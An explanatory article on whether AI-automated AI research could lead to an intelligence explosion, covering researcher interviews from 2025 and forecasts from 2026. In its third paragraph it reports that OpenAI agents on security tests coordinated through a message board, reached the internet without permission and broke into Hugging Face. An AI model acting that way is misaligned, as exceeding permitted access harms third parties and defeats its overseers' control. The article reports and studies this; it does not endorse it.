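The best reason to expect gains to carry over is that AI research might produce a better way to learn. Today's models need huge numbers of examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that needs far fewer and can update a model's weights while the model is in use. Such a model could learn a job from the little data available, much as a new employee does. But agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be poor at this kind of breakthrough, so the reply depends partly on whether AI can choose good research problems.

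Evidence from 2026 has strengthened this premise for subjects in which a computer can check the answer. AI systems became much better at mathematics and programming, and Cunningham and colleagues expect an early acceleration to include both. The premise has gained much less support for work that is hard to check. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that even a broadly capable AI would change the economy slowly, because companies have to fit it into old computer systems and deal with courts and regulators.

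Even a narrow explosion could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents needed to be good at computer security to do this, but not at most other jobs.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

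In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited: seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine from universities and five from other companies and nonprofits. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process would reinforce itself, and what milestones would reveal a rapid acceleration. They also asked whether companies would release their most capable research systems, and what risks and rules the researchers foresaw.

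Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Most of those at leading companies thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected the later steps to require conceptual breakthroughs. Computation came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

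The researchers explained the divide in several ways. Those at companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and their managers encouraged them to discuss an intelligence explosion. Some academics said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks. Sceptics replied that AI companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, and company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join.

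The numbers aren't representative of the whole field. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations, so people who took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be included. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from inside AI companies was available. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that by April 2026, models could generally beat people given eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, though they still did poorly on complex debugging.

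### Forecasts in 2026

By September 2026, prominent researchers from companies and universities had signed a paper that treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They conclude that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think the productivity gains are still below the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. They also want governments to develop ways of slowing the process before they need them.

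Individual forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. This forecast mostly concerns the first premise, while METR's question was about the pace of progress.
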